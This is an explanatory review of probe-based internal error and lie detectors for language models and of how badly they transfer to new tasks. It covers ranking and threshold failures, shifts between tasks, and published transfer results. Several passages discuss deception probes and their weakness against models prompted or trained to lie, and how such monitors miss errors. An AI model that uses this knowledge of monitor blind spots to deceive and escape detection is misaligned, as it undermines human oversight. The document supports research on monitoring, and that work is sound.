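# Predicting when an internal error detector will fail on a new task

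## What an internal error detector is, and what failure on a new task means

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some of what it writes is wrong, often with no sign of the error in the wording. An internal error detector is a small classifier, which researchers call a probe, that uses the numbers the network computes while writing to score how likely the output is to be wrong. Running the probe takes almost no extra computation because the model has already computed those numbers. Adding a threshold above which the score triggers an alarm turns the probe into a monitor, and a team can then send the flagged outputs to a person for review.

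A probe is trained on labelled examples from a particular task, called the source task. A team may then want to use it on a different task, the target task, for which they have few or no checked answers. For example, they might train a probe on trivia questions and want to use it on medical advice. Probes often do much worse on the target task. To predict whether a probe will, we need to know exactly what it computes and what counts as failure.

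### How a probe works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. At each layer, for each token, it computes a vector of numbers called an activation or hidden state. In Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, that vector has 2,560 entries. Most probes use one vector per output, so whoever builds the probe has to choose which layer and token to take it from.

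A probe's accuracy depends a good deal on which token and layer it reads. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) compared probes at different token positions on trivia questions answered by Mistral-7b-instruct. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a probe on the last token of the response scored 0.71, while a probe on the token containing the answer ("Hartford", in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut) scored 0.85. Middle to late layers tended to work best. Other probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so they predict errors rather than detect them.

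To get training data, Orgad and colleagues put questions with known answers to the model, let it respond freely, compared each response with the reference answer and labelled it correct or wrong. They left out refusals. The usual next step is logistic regression, as in the work of Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, on errors in tool calls, the structured commands by which a model operates other software:

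p = σ(w·z + b)

Here z is the activation, with each entry rescaled to mean zero and unit variance; w is a list of weights, one for each entry of z; b is a constant; and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The output p is the estimated probability of an error. For example, if z = (2, 1), w = (0.8, −0.5) and b = 0, the sum is 1.1 and p is 0.75.

Training picks the w and b that give wrong outputs high values of p and correct outputs low ones, with a penalty on large weights. The penalty is there because a detector can have far more weights than training examples. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (Jafar, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) had about 325 training examples per dataset to fit the 2,560 weights of its detector for Gemma. Many different settings of w can then fit the source task equally well, and the source data cannot show which of them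 will also work on other tasks.

### Errors and lies

An error is an output that differs from the correct answer, whatever the reason. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model that names the wrong capital because it never learned the right one has made an error but hasn't lied. If it knows the right capital and names another because its instructions require it, it has done both. Labelling lies therefore requires evidence of what the model believes. For their prompted lies, Cooney and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

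What a probe detects depends on its training labels and may not match its name. Some published "deception" probes were trained on labels for whether the instruction was deceptive. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), such probes did not consistently rank lies above honest answers, yet they still distinguished deceptive instructions from non-deceptive ones when the response made no claim that could be false. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on sycophantic lies and on lies in a dataset built to separate what is true from what the user expects to be true. Success at catching errors is thus weak evidence that a probe will catch lies, and vice versa.

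### Measures of detection

Suppose a model gives ten answers, four of them wrong. A probe scores the wrong ones 0.95, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.30, and the correct ones 0.85, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. The alarm threshold is 0.70.

| Measure | Meaning | On the ten answers | Guessing gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of errors above the threshold | 3 of 4, or 75% | Same as the false alarm rate |
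| False alarm rate | Share of correct outputs above the threshold | 1 of 6, or 17% | Same as the detection rate |
| AUROC | Chance that a random error outscores a random correct output | 18 of 24 pairs, or 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Average precision | Going down the ranking, the share of errors so far, averaged over the points where an error appears | (1 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 1/2) / 4 = 0.73 | The share of errors, here 0.4 |
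| Prediction-rejection ratio | Accuracy gained by discarding high scorers first, relative to a perfect ranking | (0.766 − 0.600) / (0.887 − 0.600) = 0.58 | 0 |

To calculate the last measure, we discard answers one at a time, highest-scoring first, compute the accuracy of the rest after each step, and average these accuracies. The average is 0.766 for the probe's ranking, 0.887 for a perfect ranking and 0.600 for a random one. The measure is the probe's gain over random divided by the perfect ranking's gain over random, so a negative value means the probe's ranking is worse than random. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio because it also works when correctness comes in degrees, as with a partly accurate summary.

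Average precision is easy to misread across tasks because the score expected from random guessing is roughly the share of errors. In the nine medical datasets that Jafar and colleagues used, that share ranged from 6.2% to 71.5%. An average precision of 0.50 would be about eight times the guessing score on the dataset with the lowest share of errors and below it on the dataset with the highest.

The two rates in the table define an operating point, but its usefulness also depends on how common errors are. If 50 of 1,000 answers contain errors, rates of 75% and 17% produce about 38 true alarms and 158 false ones, so a reviewer would find no error in about four out of five alarms.

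### Ranking failure and threshold failure

A probe can go wrong on a new task in two ways, and the remedies differ.

In a ranking failure, errors no longer score above correct outputs. *RAGScope* (2026) reports an example, though its detector uses features of the text instead of activations. The detector had an AUROC of 0.879 when all the data sources were mixed in training and testing. When it was tested on a source held out of training, its average AUROC was 0.466. On one such source, RAGTruth, it was 0.218, so correct answers usually scored higher than wrong ones. Changing the threshold would not fix this ranking. Reversing the scores would, but a team would need labels from the new task to know that it should.

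In a threshold failure, the scores keep their order but the alarm threshold is wrong. If all ten scores in the example above are halved, AUROC is still 0.75, but the top score is now 0.475, so a threshold of 0.70 catches nothing. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 restores the old result exactly. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a threshold failure that caused too many alarms in a probe for rule violations. The probe's AUROC barely changed between regulatory domains, from 0.952 to 0.943. But using one fixed threshold across domains raised the false alarm rate, measured at a 95% detection rate, to between 77% and 94%, so Sadhu and colleagues reset the threshold for each domain.

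The best threshold for a medical probe can vary widely with writing style. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) rewrote the same exam questions in several styles, from textbook prose to clinical shorthand. AUROC fell by about 0.10 on average, while one model's best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style.

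The two failures can also occur together. One lie probe that Cooney and colleagues tested had a median AUROC of 0.91 on models prompted to lie and 0.75 on models trained to lie. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, dropped from 0.85 to 0.52, which is close to chance. The probe still ranked lies above honest answers more often than chance would, but the preset threshold barely separated them.

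On a new task, a detector's scores may also become less accurate as probabilities. Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, trained a probe on English maths problems to predict success, then applied it to nine other languages. Its AUROC was 0.729, compared with 0.758 for probes trained in each language. The average gap between predicted and actual success rates was 0.125, compared with 0.031 for the native probes. Rescaling the scores narrowed that gap but didn't change AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

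### Three kinds of shift

The kind of failure to expect depends on what changed between the tasks. Formally, a task is usually a joint distribution over inputs and outcomes, which here are activations z and correctness y. This distribution can change in three standard ways.

Covariate shift means that the distribution of activations changes, but the chance of error for a given activation stays the same. The restyled exam questions come close to this, since they change the wording and keep the medical content. A probe can still fail under covariate shift because it may have learned the relation between activations and errors poorly in regions where the source task had few examples.

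In label shift, the share of errors changes, but the distribution of activations within each class (errors and correct outputs) stays the same. Paganelli and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B solved 71.6% of the problems in English and 14.5% of the same problems in Swahili, though this is not a pure case because translation also changes the activations. Pure label shift leaves AUROC, detection rate and false alarm rate unchanged, but it makes the detector's probabilities wrong, along with any forecast of how many alarms will be genuine.

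Concept shift is a change in the relation between activations and correctness, as when an activation pattern that accompanied errors in 80% of trivia answers accompanies them in 20% of summaries. Stacey and colleagues found signs of this. Probes trained separately on each kind of data still did well, so the activations still contained information about correctness, but the relation between the two had changed. Of the three shifts, this is the one that can scramble or reverse a ranking. Real changes of task usually mix all three.

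### Source drop and target drop

The obvious way to measure a loss is to compare the probe's score on the new task with its score on its own. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, showed that this can mislead, and proposed a second comparison:

- source drop = score on the source task − transferred score
- target drop = score of a probe trained on the target task − transferred score

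Their illustration also works with AUROC. Suppose a probe scores 0.90 on its own task and 0.75 on a new one, a source drop of 0.15. If a probe trained on the new task would have scored 0.80, the target drop is only 0.05. If it would have scored 0.70, the target drop is −0.05, which means the transferred probe scores higher than the native one and the whole fall comes from the new task being harder. The source drop always equals the target drop plus the difference in difficulty. In the second case, the difference in difficulty is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, so the source drop is −0.05 + 0.20 = 0.15.

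A probe's shortfall on a new task is easier to overlook when its score rises. A probe that scores 0.70 on the task it was trained on and 0.85 on an easier task seems to have improved, but a probe trained on the easier task might have scored 0.90.

If the target drop is large, training on labels from the new task would produce a better probe. If the source drop is large but there is no target drop, those labels probably would not improve the probe, and the team needs another kind of check. The native probe is an imperfect baseline when the dataset has few errors. On one medical dataset with 8 errors among 130 test answers, Jafar and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.48 from a probe trained on that dataset and 0.83 from one trained on the other eight datasets. Measuring either drop requires labels from the target task, so a team can only estimate them before deployment.

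### The token-probability baseline

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and low probabilities often accompany mistakes, so they can be used as an error score without further training. If a three-token answer has probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the probability of the sequence is their product, 0.36. Perplexity corrects for length by taking the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here 1.41. Higher perplexity means less confidence.

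A score that needs no training on a source task has no transfer loss in the ordinary sense. Sequence probability is one such score, and Stacey and colleagues measured its prediction-rejection ratio at 0.57 for short answers from Llama-3.1-8B. A probe on the model's middle layer reached 0.63 on the task it was trained on but between 0.26 and 0.46 on other tasks, where sequence probability would have been the better choice.

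The baseline varies in strength. On long answers its ratio was −0.01, no better than chance. Yeats and colleagues found that perplexity detected faulty tool calls with a mean AUROC of 0.62 in models of about 8 billion parameters and 0.80 in models of 70 billion, but their probes did better at both sizes. The baseline also needs a threshold. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) set one for a token-probability score on one question-answering dataset and applied it unchanged to three others, where balanced accuracy averaged 69%. The baseline can be computed only after the model has answered, so it cannot replace a probe meant to act before then.

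### What the assessor has to work with

How well anyone can predict failure depends on what they hold from the target task.

An assessor with no data from the new task has a description of it, the source data and the record of similar probes. The assessor can use these to practise predicting failure on tasks held out from training, but cannot examine the new task itself.

An unlabelled batch contains target inputs, the model's activations and perhaps its outputs, but no labels showing which outputs are wrong. It can show that the activations have changed, but by itself it can't show concept shift, because the same activations could occur with quite different error rates. Using the batch to adjust the probe may not help either. Jafar and colleagues aligned their source data to just under 100 unlabelled target examples per dataset, which raised AUROC by 0.035 for one medical probe and lowered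 it on reading comprehension.

A few labelled examples allow a direct but rough test of a detector. If 6% of outputs are wrong, 50 labels will contain about three errors. Small numbers of labels are also of limited use for training a replacement. In *RAGScope*, training on 25 labels per source gave an AUROC of 0.639, slightly below the 0.644 of a score that needed no training; 50 gave 0.665 and 200 gave 0.685. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *From Signals to Transfer* that probes pretrained on public benchmarks could compete with probes trained on a small set of target labels, and they suggest the pretrained probes as a starting point for adaptation.

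## Setting expectations from past transfer tests

An assessor with no data from the target task can still look up how much performance similar probes lost when researchers moved them to new tasks. These results give a base rate, which is an expected loss with a range around it, that the assessor can use until evidence from the task itself is available. The published tests support only a rough base rate because they measure loss in different ways and cover some kinds of task much better than others.

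### An early test on ten datasets

In 2024 Orgad and colleagues tested how well probes transfer among ten datasets, which included trivia, maths, film review sentiment and pronoun resolution. They used four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each target dataset, they found the token and layer where a probe trained on that dataset worked best. They then trained probes on the other datasets at the same token and layer, and tested them on the target.

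Most pairs of datasets scored above 0.5, but this is weaker evidence for a single internal signal of truth than it seemed. Orgad and colleagues reported whichever was larger, AUROC or 1 − AUROC, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.35 counted as 0.65. They did this to give credit for signals that had reversed between tasks, but a team without target labels could not exploit those signals.

The more important comparison was with a baseline that needs no training, the lowest logit among the answer tokens. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting it to a probability. On Mistral-7b-instruct, this baseline had an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia, 0.71 on maths and 0.53 on Winobias, a pronoun dataset. When Orgad and colleagues subtracted the baseline from the transfer scores, little was left for most pairs of training and test datasets, so most of the apparent transfer was no better than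 using the model's output scores.

The exceptions were mainly pairs of datasets that call for similar skills. Probes transferred among three factual-recall datasets, and among three that Orgad and colleagues class as common-sense reasoning. They concluded that models encode truthfulness in "skill-specific" ways. The asymmetric transfer between trivia and maths didn't fit this pattern, and they couldn't explain it.

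### Five distances of shift

In 2026, Stacey and colleagues introduced ProbeDrift, a test suite that provides a graded test of the question. It varies where the training data come from while keeping the target dataset and the amount of training data (1,800 examples) fixed. They trained over 2,000 probes, mostly on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Three of the target datasets have short answers, averaging about two words, and three have longer ones, averaging about 38 words.

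The table gives the results for the probe that transferred best overall, a small neural network whose input is middle-layer activations averaged over the response. The scores are prediction-rejection ratios, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Training data | Llama, short answers | Gemma, short answers | Llama, longer answers | Gemma, longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
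| The target dataset | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets, several tasks (leave-one-out) | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| None (sequence probability) | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

On short answers, the Llama probe lost about a quarter of its score in the mildest shift and around half in the other three. Sequence probability outscored the probe in all four shifts, and on Gemma it did so even on the task the probe was trained on. Stacey and colleagues tested ten other trained detectors, and only one outscored sequence probability on short answers after a shift. That detector, which used sequence probability as one of its inputs, scored 0.59 against 0.57 on Llama in the leave-one-out setting.

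The losses do not grow steadily down the table. For short answers, the Llama probe did worse when trained on the "same task" dataset, MedQUAD, a collection of medical questions, than when trained on summaries. Most of that gap comes from CoQA, a dataset of questions about a passage, where the probe trained on MedQUAD scored 0.03 and the probe trained on summaries scored 0.33. On TriviaQA, the MedQUAD probe did better, scoring 0.46 against 0.36. A plausible explanation is that CoQA and summarization both give the model a text to work from. An assessor should therefore be wary of treating two tasks as close just because both are called "question answering". Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their five settings also differ in answer length, difficulty and variety of data.

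These figures come from single training runs, and repeat runs varied more as the shift grew. On the science dataset SciQ, five runs of the Llama probe had a standard deviation of 0.03 when trained on SciQ itself and 0.10 when trained on a different task. The five runs also averaged a little lower than the reported run, at 0.29 instead of 0.35 in the different-task setting. A difference of 0.1 between two transferred probes on one dataset could easily be due to chance.

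### Design choices that matter after a shift

Two probes can score equally well on the source task and very differently on the target. Stacey and colleagues found this most clearly when they varied the layer. Moving the Llama probe from the middle layer to the last lowered its short-answer score from 0.63 to 0.54 when it was trained on short-answer data, and from 0.35 to −0.14 when it was trained on several datasets from a different task. Across six models, the middle layers were usually the most robust, but in Qwen-2.5-3B the later layers transferred better.

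Averaging activations over all the response tokens also helped mainly when the task changed. Over the same six models, the averaged version scored 0.59 on its own task and the last-token version scored 0.57. After training on a different task, they scored 0.20 and 0.08. Stacey and colleagues did not test the exact-answer token that Orgad and colleagues recommend, so its value under a large shift is still unclear.

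More data of the same kind helped little. Quadrupling the training set raised the middle-layer Llama probe's score from 0.36 to 0.40 in the leave-one-out setting and from 0.30 to 0.32 in the different-task setting, which is within the variation between runs. More complex probe architectures did not help either. Linear probes did about as well as small networks when trained by gradient descent, but worse when fitted with a closed-form solution.

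An assessor can use these results before seeing any target data. The average transfer figures for middle-layer probes are too optimistic for a probe that reads the last layer at a single token.

### Longer answers depend on the label

Unreliable labels may explain part of the near-zero scores for longer answers. Stacey and colleagues mostly labelled correctness with AlignScore, a model that scores whether a response is factually consistent with a reference. As a check, one of them compared pairs of outputs by hand and measured how well each automatic label agreed with those comparisons, on a scale where 0 is no association and 1 is full agreement. AlignScore reached 0.84 on both short-answer datasets in the check, but only 0.32 on XSum, a summarization dataset. A judgment by GPT-5 reached 0.52 on XSum. The XSum figures are imprecise because the check covered only 50 pairs per dataset, but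 they suggest that the labels for longer answers are very noisy.

The probe's scores also depended on which labels were used. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with longer answers, Stacey and colleagues trained and tested the Llama probe with GPT-5 labels instead of AlignScore labels. It scored 0.69 on its own task, 0.31 in the leave-one-out setting and 0.46 after training on a different task, compared with 0.39, 0.04 and 0.19 with AlignScore labels. When they trained with GPT-5 labels and tested with AlignScore, the probe did slightly worse than chance even on its own task. The two labels evidently measure different things, so a probe that predicts one may be a poor predictor of the other. The higher scores with GPT-5 labels come from only one model and one dataset.

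### Results by task family

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes on seven datasets and tested each on the others, mainly with Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which all test general factual knowledge. Probes for biology questions and for maths problems transferred poorly to other fields.

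They then compared the probes' weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Most pairs were below 0.5, but TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well, were above 0.7. "Orthogonal" is a little strong for this result, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Pairs with more similar weights lost less in transfer, with a correlation of 0.59, so similarity accounted for about 35% of the variation in loss. Low similarity is a useful warning sign, but the correlation is too weak to reliably predict the loss for a particular pair, and computing similarity requires a probe trained on the target task.

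Azizian and colleagues also report how well thresholds work on a new task, which most transfer studies leave out. They trained probes on six tasks and applied them to the seventh, aiming to miss at most 30% of wrong answers. With default thresholds, the probes caught 66% of errors on average and flagged 48% of correct answers. In the worst fifth of cases, they caught 31% of errors or fewer. A much stricter way of setting the threshold raised average detection to 91%, but it also flagged 76% of correct answers, too many for most teams to use.

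*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested detectors that use only a small set of a model's neurons. The method scores each neuron by how strongly it contributes to the model's computation, then keeps the few that best predict errors, typically less than 0.1% of the neurons in the layers concerned. Vaddi and Vaddi trained a separate detector for each of six domains, including law, finance, science, morals and code, in each of five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. AUROC averaged 0.783 on the domain a detector was trained on and 0.563 on the other domains, a loss of 0.220. The loss was between 0.16 and 0.29 in every model.

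Averaged over models, only 2 of the 30 cross-domain pairs had an AUROC above 0.65: law to science (0.698) and science to law (0.722). Some individual results were strongly reversed. For example, a detector trained on code in Nemotron-Mini-4B had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgments. Some of these extremes may be noise, because the test sets had only 26 to 264 examples.

An assessor should look at a detector's score after transfer as well as how much it dropped. On code, detectors from other domains had an average AUROC of 0.515, only 0.07 below the native detector. The drop was small because the native detector itself scored just 0.585, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

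**Code generation.** Ordinary probes did much better on code in a master's thesis by Klassert (2026), *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*. The thesis covers four recent open models and two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (algorithmic problems) and BigCodeBench (programs that must use software libraries correctly). The correctness labels came from test suites, so they are more objective than most in this literature.

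Probes transferred between the two benchmarks had an average AUROC 0.07 lower than native probes, with differences ranging from a gain of 0.006 to a loss of 0.127. With Qwen3-Coder, a probe trained on BigCodeBench had a higher AUROC on LiveCodeBench (0.824) than on BigCodeBench (0.684), but still did worse than a native LiveCodeBench probe (0.903).

Prompt format accounted for some of the loss. When Klassert reworded the BigCodeBench prompts to resemble those of LiveCodeBench, the average loss on LiveCodeBench fell from 0.108 to 0.073. Shifts within one benchmark caused even smaller losses. Holding out one of BigCodeBench's seven programming domains, such as cryptography or networking, led to an average loss of between 0.001 and 0.022, depending on the model. All these figures are somewhat optimistic because each reports the best of six token positions, which a team without target labels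 could not identify.

**Answers grounded in documents.** Some systems retrieve documents and ask the model to answer from them, so the detector has to catch statements that the documents do not support. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) have a second model read the finished answer, and their probe uses that model's activations instead of those of the model that wrote it. They trained probes on 15,090 labelled answers from the RAGTruth benchmark and got AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on its test set, depending on which model read the answers.

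On a second benchmark, HaluEval, the same probes had AUROCs of 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summarization. RAGTruth has no dialogues, so the weaker dialogue result is unsurprising. RAGTruth does include summaries, yet the probes scored 0.10 to 0.17 lower on HaluEval's summaries than on RAGTruth's. Rathmayr and colleagues did not train probes on HaluEval itself for comparison, so some of this drop may reflect harder data.

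Changing the model that wrote the answers mattered far less. Leaving one of the six writing models out of training reduced performance by at most about 0.02. This result should not be applied to ordinary probes, which read the writing model's own activations and cannot be moved to another model as easily.

### Evidence for wider transfer

The best results come from probes trained on richer or more varied data. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, looked for invented names, dates and citations in answers several paragraphs long. They had a language model with web search check each item, then trained a probe to score every token. An item's score is the highest among its tokens.

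On Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87. Training small additions to the model's weights along with the probe raised this to 0.90. A version of semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, had an AUROC of 0.71. The labels were imperfect, since a human annotator agreed with them in 84% of 50 cases.

How well the probes transferred between long and short answers depended on which they were trained on. Probes that Obeso and colleagues trained on long answers worked well on short questions, but probes trained on short questions did worse on long answers than those trained on long ones. The probes also detected wrong answers to maths problems, although they were trained only to detect invented items. This is evidence that a probe can work outside its own task family.

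Stacey and colleagues later ran the released probes on their own datasets, where the prediction-rejection ratio was 0.38 for short answers and −0.02 for longer ones. The low score on longer answers can be reconciled with the probes' earlier success on long factual answers. Stacey and colleagues treated each response as a single item, which the probes were not designed for, and two of their three longer-answer datasets consist of summaries. A summary can be unfaithful to its source without inventing any name or date. The retest shows that the earlier success does not carry over to every task with longer outputs.

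Training on many datasets is the other promising approach. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a probe only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It was 82% accurate on TruthfulQA but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. After training on more than 40 datasets, accuracy rose to about 70% on types of task left out of training. The number of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, and about ten examples from each dataset were enough for good results.

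An accuracy of 70% is well above chance but modest for a monitor. If a probe is right 70% of the time on both wrong and correct outputs, and 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, it catches 70 errors and raises 270 false alarms. Liu and colleagues also took the wrong answers in their test from multiple-choice options, altered facts or text written by GPT models. A probe that detects false text from these sources may not detect the mistakes made by the model it monitors.

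Liu and colleagues show that training on many datasets is better than training on one, but Azizian and colleagues found that probes trained on six tasks still fell well short of a probe trained on the seventh. The two findings are compatible, because Azizian and colleagues compared broad training with training on the target task itself. In the ProbeDrift results, training on nine datasets beat training on one, but neither matched training on the target's own data. An assessor should expect a smaller loss from a probe with broad training, especially if the training data include something close to the target.

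### Why published verdicts conflict

The same result can support opposite conclusions, depending on which comparison a paper reports. In the leave-one-out setting, the Llama probe's ratio for short answers was 0.46. That is well above chance, so the probe transfers, and it is 73% of the score on the probe's own task, so the probe is fairly robust. But sequence probability scored 0.57, so a team would do better using that instead of the probe.

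Stacey and colleagues surveyed earlier probe papers and found that no two had tested transfer on the same combination of datasets, and that 54% had tested only one kind of shift. Many of the favourable results came from mild shifts, such as training on a mixture that already included similar tasks. Papers can report "out-of-distribution" results whether they hold out one question-answering dataset among several or move from trivia to summaries, but the results of these two tests will usually differ.

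Missing baselines also make transfer look better. In the same survey, 46% of the papers had no strong token-probability baseline, so readers cannot tell whether the new detector adds anything to those probabilities after the shift. The survey also found that 61% did not compare their method with a plain probe on a middle layer, so any robustness might come from a good choice of layer rather than from the new method.

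Synthetic tests are another source of disagreement. Researchers often write true and false statements from templates, or ask another model to produce the false ones, because this gives clean labels with little effort. Positive claims about transfer are often based on such data. The statements tend to be short and uniform, and the model under test did not produce them. Results on naturally occurring mistakes deserve more weight for a monitor that has to catch a model's own errors.

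### A base rate for a new task

To estimate a probe's score on a new task, the assessor judges how far the task is from the probe's training data, finds the drop in score in the most similar past tests, and subtracts it from the score that a probe trained on the new task would probably reach. That score is unknown, so the assessor can use the original probe's score on its own task instead, but the estimate will be too high if the new task is harder. The assessor should then compare the estimate with a token-probability baseline.

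Suppose a trivia probe has an AUROC of 0.85 and a team wants to use it on legal questions. Because the domain changes, the closest match is the average cross-domain loss of 0.22 that Vaddi and Vaddi found, which gives an expected AUROC of 0.63. The loss ranged from 0.06 to 0.39 across their 30 domain pairs, so the plausible range is 0.46 to 0.79. If token probabilities usually reach about 0.70 on similar questions, the probe is more likely than not the worse choice. The range is still too wide to rule the probe out, and only evidence from the target task can narrow it.

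The table below lists expected losses, where "ratio" means the prediction-rejection ratio. Losses in the ratio and in AUROC are on different scales, so they cannot be compared directly. Most of the models tested have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the largest has 70 billion, so the losses may not hold for the largest current models.

| Change from training to target | Loss in past tests | Source | Where the evidence is thin |
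|---|---|---|---|
| New subject, same benchmark and prompt format | 0.00 to 0.02 AUROC on average | Klassert | Code only; best of six token positions |
| New benchmark, same kind of work: code | 0.07 AUROC on average, 0.13 at most | Klassert | Two benchmarks; best of six token positions |
| New benchmark, same kind of work: grounded summaries | 0.10 to 0.17 AUROC | Rathmayr and colleagues | No native probe for comparison; a second model does the reading |
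| New dataset, varied training data, short answers | 0.17 to 0.23 in the ratio | Stacey and colleagues | Two models, three target datasets |
| Different domain and kind of work | 0.22 AUROC on average, with some reversals | Vaddi and Vaddi | Neuron-based detectors; small test sets |
| Different kind of work, short answers | 0.28 to 0.37 in the ratio | Stacey and colleagues | Two models; results vary between training runs |
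| Any new dataset, answers of roughly 20 to 55 words | 0.20 to 0.37 in the ratio, leaving almost nothing | Stacey and colleagues | Depends heavily on how correctness is labelled |
| From short answers to several paragraphs | Substantial, but no reliable figure | Obeso and colleagues | One study, covering invented names, dates and citations |

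## Finding out why a detector does not transfer

Past tests give an assessor a rough idea of how much a probe will lose on a new task, but the right remedy depends on the cause. There are three main possibilities:

- The probe relies on a shortcut, meaning a feature such as answer length that goes with errors on the source task but not on the target.
- The target activations hold little information about correctness that a probe can use.
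- The information is there, but it lies along another direction, so reading it takes different weights.

### Comparing three probes

To tell these causes apart, a team needs labelled examples from both tasks. It trains a native probe on the target task and a joint probe on both tasks, then compares them with the transferred probe on target examples not used to train any of the three.

| Transferred | Native | Joint | Likely cause | Remedy |
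|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Little usable signal | Try other layers, tokens and prompts, then another kind of detector |
| Low | High | High | One direction works on both tasks, but the source labels did not single it out | Add training data in which the shortcut fails, or data from the target |
| Low | High | Low | No single direction works on both tasks | Train a separate probe for the target |

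Suppose a trivia probe has an AUROC of 0.63 on legal questions. If a native legal probe reaches only 0.66, better training data would hardly help. If the native probe reaches 0.82 and the joint probe 0.80, one set of weights can serve both tasks, but training on trivia labels alone did not find it. If the native probe reaches 0.82 but the joint probe only 0.68, the team should plan on a separate probe for legal questions. The team should also test the joint probe on trivia, since it could do well on legal questions but poorly on the source task. Its combined error on the two tasks is a rough estimate of the joint error λ in error bounds.

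A high joint score doesn't show whether the transferred probe relied on a shortcut. To find out, the team has to guess the cue and test the probe on examples where the cue doesn't predict correctness. A high joint score also doesn't prove that the model has one common signal for both tasks, because a linear probe can add two task-specific directions. The sum will work on both tasks as long as neither direction adds much noise to the other's task. The three training sets should be the same size, because training on more examples would give the joint probe an unfair advantage.

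### When the target holds little signal

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found both a weak signal and a changed direction (*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*). They gave models of 2 to 9 billion parameters true and false statements and trained linear probes to tell the true ones from the false ones. The statements ranged from "The city of Paris is in France" to claims about how many of five listed cities are in a given country, and from equations with one arithmetic operation to equations with three. Because the models did not write the statements, the results are only indirect evidence about detecting a model's own errors.

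On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on claims about two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on claims about five, while a native probe had 0.82, so the transferred probe missed a signal that was present. A model can check the two-city claims by looking up each city without counting, so the two tasks may require different computations. On three-operation equations, by contrast, even the native probe reached only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the equation was correct, so no choice of source data would have produced a good monitor.

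A low native score may reflect the prompt more than the task. When the instructions were worded differently, probes trained on the same three-operation equations did pick up a signal that transferred to simple facts.

Whether a probe transfers also depends on its layer. Probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on their own task from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 they ranked negated facts ("The city of Paris is not in Australia") almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. Probes trained on the same data in the middle layers handled negation well. The early probes had evidently picked up a feature tied to affirmative wording. Poulis and colleagues also found that truth became readable later in the network for arithmetic than for simple facts. A team should therefore repeat the three-probe comparison at several layers before concluding that the signal is missing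 or that its direction has changed.

### Shortcuts in the answer

If the correct answers in a dataset tend to be longer, a probe can score well by detecting length. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) remove such cues by changing what the probe predicts. They append the word "True" or "False" to the model's answer and read the activation at that word. The probe predicts whether the word correctly labels the answer. The examples are divided equally among the four combinations of a correct or incorrect answer with "True" or "False".

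| Model's answer | Appended word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | Agree |
| Correct | False | Disagree |
| Wrong | True | Disagree |
| Wrong | False | Agree |

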